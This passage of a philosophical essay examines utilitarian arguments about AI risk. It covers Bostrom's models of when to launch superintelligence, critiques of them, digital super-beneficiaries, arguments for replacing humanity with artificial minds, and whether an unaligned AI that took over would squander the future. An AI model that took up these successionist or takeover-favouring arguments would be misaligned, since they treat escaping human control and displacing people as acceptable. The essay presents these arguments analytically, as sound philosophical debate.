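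How much this objection matters depends on the claim being defended. If AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and people can do something about it, that is an excellent reason to work on it, even without counting the future lives the supercluster could support. The astronomical numbers are necessary only for the stronger, fanatical claim that AI deserves priority over everything else, even if the chance of making a difference is minute. People who doubt the total view also tend to be drawn to this conclusion, since anyone who gives that view even a small chance of being right, and then multiplies by 10<sup>38</sup>, will end up acting as if it were certain.

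This reasoning need not stop at AI either. Some people think there is a tiny chance of producing infinite value, and any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, would outweigh Bostrom's figure. Thorstad doubts that we could produce infinite value in the finite region of space we can reach. But a utilitarian who relies on expected value alone could ignore the possibility only if they were completely certain that we couldn't.

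Some effective altruists take the problem seriously. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, on the time of perils, is part of a series in which researchers consider alternatives to maximising expected value and test whether maximising it favours reducing existential risk over all other causes.

### Effects nobody can foresee

The other well-known objection is that we have no idea what our actions will do in the distant future, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*. Bostrom noted that almost any act with significant effects on the future changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people exist. A civil servant who moves a meeting by ten minutes may change when several colleagues get home and which children they have. Within a few centuries, those children's descendants might include a tyrant or the inventor of a vaccine. If the value of an act depends mostly on such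 effects, a utilitarian seems unable to say whether moving the meeting was right.

We can reasonably ignore the problem in the meeting example. We have no more reason to expect a tyrant from one timing than from the other, so these possibilities cancel out. But when there are specific reasons on both sides, we can't simply assume that the good and bad effects are equally large. For example, research on deflecting asteroids could help protect humanity, but Ord thinks it may be a bad idea because people would probably also use the technology for mining and war, which could make an asteroid impact more likely.

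Extinction's long-term effects are easier to predict than those of other events because they last. If humanity dies out in 2080, no humans will be alive in the year 10,000. If an act makes extinction less likely this century, and the future is worth having, its most important long-term effect is clear, and we only need to forecast decades ahead to identify it. This is a good reply to the objection that we can't predict the distant future, and it explains why utilitarians who care about that future so often work on survival instead of, say, the art or tax policy of the next millennium.

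The utilitarian case for reducing extinction risk requires that we can tell whether an act makes extinction less likely. With AI, this is often uncertain. Suppose a new technique makes AI systems easier to control, which cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points. It also makes them easier to sell, which brings more powerful systems before anyone is ready and adds 0.3 points. The technique then raises the risk by 0.1 points overall, even though it did what its inventors intended. In practice, both figures would be guesses, and multiplying them by 10<sup>38</sup> lives doesn't help us tell which is larger.

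## Life extension and the case for faster AI

Total utilitarians can accept a delay that makes superintelligence safer, because they care equally about benefits to people alive now and to people born in a million years. A transhumanist who hopes to become posthuman herself needs superintelligence to arrive within her lifetime. If she also holds a person-affecting view instead of the total view, she has a reason to want it developed faster.

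### Living long enough to benefit

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered a utilitarian whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. This includes our descendants in principle, but almost any large decision changes which people are born, so it rarely makes any particular future person better or worse off. Such a utilitarian would therefore mostly consider the interests of people already alive.

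On this view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. If nobody alive in 2003 would reach the posthuman era, sudden extinction that year would have taken about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian might reasonably work on any of these, depending on where she could do the most good.

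The comparison changes if some people now alive might live to see a cure for ageing. Bostrom thought nobody could justify putting the chance of this below, say, 1 per cent, because technological forecasts have such a poor record. If the cure led to a billion years of subjective life, a 1 per cent chance of it would give ten million years in expectation, or 250,000 times the 40 years a person would otherwise have. He admitted that extra resources may add little to well-being, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he saw no clear reason why longer life and greater mental powers should lose their value in the same way.

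A person with these hopes could lose nearly everything to either old age or extinction, so she has to balance the two risks. Bostrom did not say how she should weigh them.

### A 97 per cent risk

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out when superintelligence should be launched. In reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will follow within decades. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of existing people, setting aside digital minds, aliens and other matters he calls "arcane".

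In his simplest model, we either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

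(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, the average person would still gain two years, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42.

The limit falls to 33 per cent if a successful launch adds only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60. More generally, let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the annual death rate before superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

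*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so a life expectancy of 40 years gives an *m*<sub>0</sub> of 1/40, or 0.025. Doubling the quality of life raises the limit from 33 to 67 per cent in the 60-year case, but only from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent in the 1,400-year case.

The acceptable risk also depends on the transhumanist hope that superintelligence would lengthen or improve life. If it would do neither, the fraction equals 1 and the acceptable risk is zero. A person-affecting utilitarian who expects neither benefit therefore has no reason under this formula to gamble on AI.

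### How long to wait

Researchers might make superintelligence safer if they had more time, so Bostrom's next model allows for a delay. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that launching today would kill everyone, and suppose this risk falls by the same fraction every year. For a fall of 10 per cent a year, the continuous rate *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the risk after *t* years is *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. A person's expected remaining years are then

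(1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The first part is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that waiting pays as long as the risk is above

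(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

With the figures above, this is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year takes 9.4 years to reach that level, so 9.4 years is the best delay.

If the risk is 50 per cent, one more year of work lowers it by about five percentage points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes, and half of them would have survived a launch, so waiting lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by about 1.25 points. The delay is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is 10 per cent, a year's work gains only about one point, which is less than the 2.25 points lost by waiting.

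If the risk starts at 50 per cent, an immediate launch gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910, although a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. Waiting 37 years, until the risk falls to 1 per cent, gives only about 570. A total utilitarian who expected a billion-year future would wait about 170 years at the same rate of progress, provided nothing else threatened humanity in the meantime.

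The table gives the best delay for a range of cases, with one correction to the published figures. For a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, the published delay is 14.3 years, but a reader who re-ran the model found that it should be 31.4, and the formula gives the same result.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now | 95% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
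| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 0.1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 16.9 years |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Delays are short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done, and when safety hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly.

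The length of life gained has surprisingly little effect on when to launch. If a successful launch gave people a billion years instead of 1,400, the level of risk at which they should stop waiting would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. The value of each future year almost cancels out here, as it did completely in the total utilitarian's choice between speed and safety. The two views disagree about timing because each year of delay shortens a billion-year future by only a billionth, while the present population loses a fortieth of its members.

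The reader who found the error in the table also suspected that the delay would never end. After three years the average person alive will still have about 40 years left, so running the model again will apparently produce the same recommendation to wait. But the formula sets the level of risk at which to stop waiting, not a number of years to wait, so the remaining wait is shorter if the risk has fallen in the meantime. Bostrom worries about a more practical version of this problem, in which the people in charge are never very old or very sick and so always have their own reasons to postpone.

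### Caring less about distant years

These figures give a person's nine-hundredth year the same weight as her next one, which many people would not do. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years count for about 18 and 1,400 for about 33, so the limit on acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never falls from 97 to 44 per cent. The 97 per cent, the most striking number in the paper, therefore depends on giving full weight to centuries that few people have thought about. Discounting has less effect on timing. In the example with a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, it raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

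The prospect of a better life shortens the delay. With the same discount rate, it falls to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and to 4.1 if it is ten times as good. It never reaches zero, because even an infinitely good life would not justify launching while the risk was above 34 per cent. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays as good as it is now, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 if life becomes twice as good, since impatient people want the improvement to start soon.

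Bostrom also considers that each extra year may be worth less than the one before. He notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He draws on studies of how people value length of life, and in his main version the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. A doubled lifespan is then worth about 1.67 times as much, so a person would refuse the coin flip but accept a risk of death of up to about 40 per cent for the same reward. I suspect many people would refuse that too, which would make the adjustment too small. With a 3 per cent discount rate and doubled quality of life, the adjustment lengthens the delay in the example from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the launch would then go ahead at a risk of about 21 per cent.

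Diminishing returns matter more when AI's main benefit is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones studies a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 10 units, and doubling everyone's income adds one unit. If every further doubling also adds one, ten doublings make a year worth 20 units, and a planner would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent to get there. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, growth can never add more than two units, and the planner would accept at most 17 per cent. This limit doesn't apply to longer life, which adds more years instead of more consumption in each year. If the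 AI also doubled everyone's lifespan, the second planner would accept a risk of up to 58 per cent. Jones likewise finds that the tolerable risk is much greater when AI lowers mortality. A large gamble therefore looks reasonable more because AI might defeat ageing than because it might make people rich.

### The old and the young

An average of 40 remaining years conceals a conflict of interest. Applying Bostrom's formula to an old woman with eight years left, and keeping the 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, she should want superintelligence now. A child with 70 years left should want to wait 14 years. (The formula assumes that a person's death rate stays constant, which is particularly unrealistic for a child, but the direction of the difference is clear.)

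Some ethical theories, called prioritarian, give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that these theories favour an earlier launch, because the sick, the poor and the old have less to lose and often can't wait for better odds. He reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average despite being younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower, so their youth doesn't imply that they would prefer a later date.

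The result depends on who counts as badly off. The old may be better off, since they have already had more life. Bostrom replies by imagining a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty unless they receive a drug that would let them live to fifty, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it merely for having lived less so far.

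A more serious rival is the view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. The old would then have little to gain or lose from launching superintelligence, while a failed launch could deprive the young of most of a full life, so the best delay would be significantly longer. Bostrom answers that extra years seem unappealing now because old age so often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

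He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but it counts against another part of his argument. Their answers imply that a year in their current health was worth at least eleven-twelfths of a healthy one, so restoring their health would far from double the value of a year. The models in which life becomes twice or ten times as good require a much larger improvement.

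People also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The simple timing model assumes that somebody could launch a superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a later model. Researchers can study only the predecessors of artificial general intelligence until it exists, when they can test the actual system and use its abilities in their own work. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

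In one scenario, researchers already have the system. They reduce the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months, then by 25 per cent over the next year, by 5 per cent in each of the following five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it falls to about 26 per cent after 1.3 years, and they should launch then.

Now suppose that the system is ten years away, and that the risk would fall by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. If someone could choose both when it arrives and how long to pause, the best plan would be to get it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. This is what Bostrom means by "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By my arithmetic, hurrying means launching at a risk of about 26 per cent, instead of the 16 per cent that would remain after ten years and the same pause. Someone who hurries accepts the extra ten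 points of risk to save people who would otherwise die during the decade.

The slogan relies heavily on the windfall. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect one, but the 70 per cent figure is an assumption. If having the finished system made little difference to safety work, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it and then stop.

The argument also assumes that people will keep dying at the present rate. If other medical advances reduced mortality to 1/1,400 a year once the system existed, the best pause in the first scenario would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years with a discount rate of 3 per cent, and to 14.9 years with a rate of 1.5 per cent. One reader complained that Bostrom admits this possibility could change the answer considerably but never estimates how likely it is. The complaint is fair, since the paper varies its other assumptions so thoroughly. In the comments, Bostrom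 agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone uses them.

Choosing a fixed launch date may be a mistake. Bostrom models a series of safety tests, where the system is launched early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Testing brings the average launch forward in some scenarios and delays it in others. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

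A real pause could also drive research into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, although he thought any such lead was only a few months long. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### Consent

This did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper recommends launching immediately in some cases even when the risk is 95 per cent. In the basic timing model, this happens only if waiting would not make AI any safer. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, the recommended delay would be 15.5 years. But Häggström's main objections do not depend on these numbers.

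The first objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient who chooses an operation risks only her own life, while a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. Häggström concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

Jan Kulveit made a related point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that the surgery analogy puts a utilitarian planner in the patient's place and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and so can whoever decides about AI. I think this is right, but a calculation that is neutral about who should decide can't show that anyone may launch a superintelligence over the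 objections of the people it might kill.

### What people actually want

Häggström also doubts that most people care so single-mindedly about their own future well-being. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess seems plausible. Someone could reply that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought clearly. He calls this a kind of paternalism and rejects it when the gamble carries a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone.

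He cares about future generations, but the model leaves that concern out. Kulveit listed similar omissions, such as people's wishes that their children have happy lives, that the world not end, and that they understand the world they live in. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for relatives, that AI might make the world easier to understand, and that wanting the world to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. He had planned to include that analysis but left it for future work because the text was already long.

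The commenter habryka argued that hardly anyone is indifferent to whether humanity continues. He was confident that practically all politicians, if asked, would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, whom they often burden with debt. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which respondents did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way.

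This evidence shows that people give future generations less weight than total utilitarians do. But the model gives no weight to whether future generations exist, and the infertility example suggests that very few people would agree with that.

Habryka added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Suppose that people in 1500 had an elixir with a 10 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90 per cent chance of killing them all. By Bostrom's simplest formula they should have drunk it, and we would probably not be here. A strict person-affecting utilitarian can reply, though few people would find it comforting, that drinking it would have wronged nobody, since we would never have existed to lose anything.

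### One perspective among several

Bostrom says he never claimed that this is the right way to decide. In the comments he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as his final position, but that it might be one part of a more complicated ethics. He suggested imagining a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories have seats and none decides alone. He added that his earlier papers had isolated the impersonal perspective in much the same way.

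Häggström had anticipated this defence and called the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause". He believes Bostrom is responsible for publishing this analysis first and postponing the other, since politicians or AI companies may act on it before the other appears. Kulveit also expected people to quote the surgery metaphor and the slogan without the assumptions behind them.

habryka was right that some of the paper's sentences go further than working out what a theory implies, which is ordinary philosophy. The title does refer to "existing people", but the conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations don't count. The wording also differs between the two published copies. In one it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the other it is only "plausible".

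### Killing most people to save the rest

The reader who corrected the table also raised a more disturbing objection, based on a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. Instead of a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, we can then imagine that 97 per cent of people certainly die and the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, which is more than 40, so the simplest model favours both, even though most people would regard the second as mass murder.

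The reader argued that a probable extinction is worse than a certain massacre that leaves survivors for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3 per cent could rebuild and have children. This repeats Parfit's comparison of the two wars. A person-affecting utilitarian who counts only expected years of life sees no difference between the two outcomes.

Bostrom replied that he had not meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only that developing the technology raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. It leaves out considerations such as fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought that killing people chosen by lottery might differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery would also leave the survivors vastly better off than the victims, which matters to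 people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

These replies defend the model by appealing to values it leaves out. That is consistent with treating the model as one perspective among several, but the same values can also count against an early launch. Someone who thinks it matters how people die, and not only how long they can expect to live, may object to imposing a large risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

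A small concern for future generations lengthens the delay considerably. In another comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the same reader calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months. Those willing to make that sacrifice would wait about 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent, and they could still expect to live for roughly a thousand years.

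## Replacement by AI and the weight of suffering

Total utilitarians have no basic reason to care whether future generations are human, though people who would postpone superintelligence for the sake of those generations probably imagine them that way. If digital minds could be happier than people and far more numerous, the best future on the total view might contain no humans. And if preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, a vast and mostly happy future could be worse than an empty one. In either case, human extinction might not be the worst outcome.

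### Minds that are cheap to please

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gains so much more from every resource than anyone else loses that utilitarians ought to give it everything, even our lives. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could make this a practical problem. They use the more neutral term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

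"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. One is that digital minds may need very few resources to stay alive. If the energy that supports a person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would produce 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also multiply as fast as someone could build the hardware, so a few might become billions well within a human lifetime.

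Their pleasures might be stronger too. Evolution may have made our pains more intense than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer could design a mind whose pleasures are as intense as our worst pains. If well-being is getting what you want, the engineer's job is even easier, because a mind could be designed to want only that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already true. Many people would deny that such a mind had a wonderful life, and some versions of the theory exclude such odd wishes.

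Shulman and Bostrom also expect digital minds to think thousands of times faster than we do. For a total utilitarian, this speed at first adds little to the minds' advantage, because a mind that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware, and one fast mind is worth about as much as two slow ones. Speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because the extra years of experience go to a mind that already exists. Even someone who sees no value in creating happy people may have to count those years.

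*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the original paper conflates efficient individuals with efficient populations. It defines a super-beneficiary as an individual, but rapid copying makes only the population efficient, and each copy might gain no more from its share than a human would. This difference need not matter to a total utilitarian, but someone who would give a scarce drug to the patient who gains most from it need not agree that a million slight improvements outweigh one patient's life.

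Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries already existed, simple utilitarianism would require us to transfer all our resources to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

People who reject utilitarianism face a milder form of the problem. Suppose a million people and a million digital minds share a fund that pays everyone an equal basic income. If the digital minds copy themselves until there are a billion of them, each share falls to about a five-hundredth of its original size. The digital minds might live comfortably on that, but the people would starve and be outvoted in every election. To prevent this, a government would have to favour humans or limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom think limits could be fair, since we would presumably accept limits on human reproduction if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into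 a machine.

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it could also be more than 90 per cent as good, from an ordinary human point of view, as humans keeping everything, because the total would be so large. On Bostrom's earlier estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> stars in the supercluster, the human share would be a billion stars, or about one for every eight people now alive.

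A utilitarian tempted to seize the human share as well should refrain if the attempt had more than a one in 10,000 chance of losing everything. But if it carried no risk, she would still have a reason to try, because on Bostrom's figures that share could support 10<sup>34</sup> digital minds. This makes the compromise hard to maintain once the digital minds are much more powerful than we are. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it, and ask whether it would be wrong to engineer their consent.

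We could also avoid creating super-beneficiaries. One reason, given by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, is that they would have a stronger claim than humans to whatever both needed. Narveson's person-affecting view also supports not creating them, because it recognises no duty to create happy beings and forbids us to harm existing people by doing so. But it protects humans only until someone creates a super-beneficiary anyway, because the new being's happiness then counts like anybody else's.

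### Stepping aside

Shiller reaches a similar conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* without relying on total utilitarianism. He begins with a principle most people accept, that we should not greatly harm later generations for a small benefit to ourselves. This principle makes it wrong to continue warming the planet, even though our choice will affect which people are born. Shiller sees no good way to accept it while denying that we should greatly *benefit* later generations when doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us.

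He then assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant feature we like and leave out our own vices and illnesses. Their lives could be much better than ours and use less land and energy. On this argument, we should make our successors artificial and let the human race die out.

Suppose the Earth can support either ten billion humans at an average well-being of 50 or ten billion artificial people at 90. The artificial population has higher average and total well-being, so rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to defeat the argument for replacement.

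Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to take part or that people should lose the right to have children.

A transhumanist would ask why we shouldn't improve ourselves instead. Shiller replies that evolution did not make human bodies easy to repair, and that starting from scratch will probably be simpler. Even perfected humans would need farms and houses. Transhumanists usually want people to become posthuman, but someone who cares only about how much well-being each acre produces may prefer to create new beings without transforming existing people. To accommodate those who value humanity's contribution to the diversity of life, Shiller suggests small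 communities with a token number of humans.

The argument depends heavily on the sacrifice being small. Many people want grandchildren, and want their languages, religions and families to continue after them. Shiller compares such attachments to biases in favour of one's own race or sex. But their disappointment would still be part of the sacrifice, whether or not he approves of its source, and if billions of people felt it strongly, the principle might not apply.

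Someone could also accept one of Shiller's two principles without the other by holding that we owe later generations a decent life but not the best one possible. They could then condemn ruining the climate without concluding that humanity should make way for happier successors. Shiller accepts that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we can make conscious machines or know that we have done so, claim that something irreplaceable would be lost with humanity, or hold that we owe the future very little.

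### Waiting to find out

Nobody knows whether digital minds would be conscious. If they weren't, replacing humanity would leave the universe without anyone to enjoy it.

This doubt alone does not stop a utilitarian who maximises expected value from favouring replacement. Suppose there is an even chance that the machines are conscious, and that a conscious machine civilisation would be worth 1,000 times as much as a human one. Replacing humanity immediately then has an expected value of 500 human futures, compared with one for never replacing it.

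But Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed applies here too. Researchers could study machine consciousness for a century, and replace humanity only if they found that the machines were conscious. If the future lasts a billion years, the delay loses a ten-millionth of its value, or 0.00005 human futures in expectation. Waiting also lets humanity survive if the machines turn out to be unconscious, which adds half a human future in expectation. The expected gain from waiting is therefore about 10,000 times the expected loss, if a century of research would answer the question. If no research could ever answer it, the calculation would still favour replacement, and many people will take that as a reason to distrust the calculation.

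If people have a right not to be killed, no amount of machine happiness can justify killing them. Many utilitarians give some weight to theories that include such rights, and Shulman and Bostrom present their compromise partly as a hedge against moral error. But a right not to be killed doesn't rule out Shiller's proposal, which involves no killing, or determine how humans and digital minds should divide the stars.

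### Would an unaligned AI waste the future?

Shiller's artificial people are wise, loyal and good-humoured because their makers want them to be. An AI that escaped human control might have none of these traits, so a utilitarian who would welcome Shiller's successors could still fear a hostile takeover more than almost anything.

Matthew Barnett thinks utilitarians have not justified this conclusion. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he argues that an asteroid that killed everyone could leave nobody to build a future civilisation, whereas AIs that killed or displaced us might settle the galaxy themselves. Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste applies to the asteroid, but it applies to AI only if a civilisation of AIs would be worth much less than a human one. Barnett suspects that people who assume this have a "speciesist" preference for humans, and he compares replacement by AI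 with the ordinary replacement of each human generation by the next.

He accepts that extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. But once we set aside the astronomical stakes, he thinks we should weigh that disaster against the medical benefits that existing people would lose through delay, as Bostrom's later paper does. He thinks people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent generally have a personal reason to favour faster AI, while those who put it above 50 per cent could sensibly favour delay.

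A commenter objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be comparably valuable. He answered that nobody had shown it would be less valuable, and that we should suspend judgement until we know more. Another commenter said that AIs probably won't care about the things humans care about. Barnett replied that humans disagree among themselves about what matters, and that measuring an AI civilisation by human values begs the question.

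In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano separated the question of whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether we should be happy to hand the universe over to it. A sadist, for instance, deserves moral concern but would make a poor successor. Christiano thought that some AIs with aims unlike ours might be good successors, and that building one could be a fallback if alignment failed. But he doubted that an unaligned AI would be a good successor by default. People tend to compare AIs to the children they raise, but he thought it equally accurate to compare them to the companies people start, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

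How much this matters depends on how much well-being arises as a by-product of other activities. Suppose that each resource devoted to creating happy lives produces one unit of well-being, and that each other resource produces a thousandth of a unit. If humans devoted 1 per cent of their resources to creating happy lives, their future would be worth 0.011 units per resource. If the AIs devoted nothing to it, theirs would be worth 0.001, or about a tenth as much. But if the AIs devoted 2 per cent, their future would be worth nearly twice as much as ours. Barnett is right that nobody has good evidence about these percentages, and few humans now spend even 1 per cent of their wealth on making strangers happy.

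A utilitarian who cannot tell whether an AI or a human future would be better still has a reason to delay an irreversible AI takeover, even if she has no preference for her own species. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human one, so that on average they are worth the same. If humans stay in control and learn which is true, they can hand over power in the good case and keep it in the bad case. Waiting is then worth 1.5 human futures on average, while an immediate takeover is worth one. An AI that had already taken over would be unlikely to give power back. The reason to delay is weaker if humans would refuse to hand over power whatever they learned, which seems quite possible.

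### Successionists who don't count happiness

*Successionism* is the belief that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Several of its best-known supporters are not utilitarians. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes Turing Award-winning computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that extinction would be "OK" if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He has also called succession to AI inevitable.

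Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, is the leading figure in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He thinks attachment to the human form is too restrictive for anyone who wants to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe. AI Frontiers describes accelerationists as seeking more intelligence, complexity and energy use. But they disagree about the details. In the comments on *Unpicking Extinction*, a discussion of the movement's attitude to human survival, one reader denied that Verdon simply wants entropy to increase as fast as possible.

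The difference from utilitarianism is clearest in the case of a galaxy full of brilliant machines that use enormous amounts of energy and feel nothing. Someone who values intelligence or energy use for its own sake would think this galaxy excellent, while a utilitarian would consider it worthless and prefer a single planet of contented sheep.

Some accelerationists also appeal to evolution or, in Verdon's phrase, to the "will of the universe". This is a weak argument, since a natural process doesn't necessarily have good results. And if succession is inevitable, nobody needs to help it along. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Google co-founder Larry Page told guests at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page didn't rely on naturalness alone, but his claim that digital life is desirable still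 needs a separate justification.

People can oppose successionists without insisting that humans keep their biological bodies. *Unpicking Extinction* reports that Yudkowsky, one of e/acc's main opponents, bases his objection on the fragility of value rather than on preserving biological humans.

### "Suicidal Compassion"

*Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) treats utilitarians as more dangerous than accelerationists because they are supposedly more influential and sound kinder. Its main claim is that utilitarians inside AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines. It concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction, but argues that some would accept the risk if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping a chance of near-maximal well-being.

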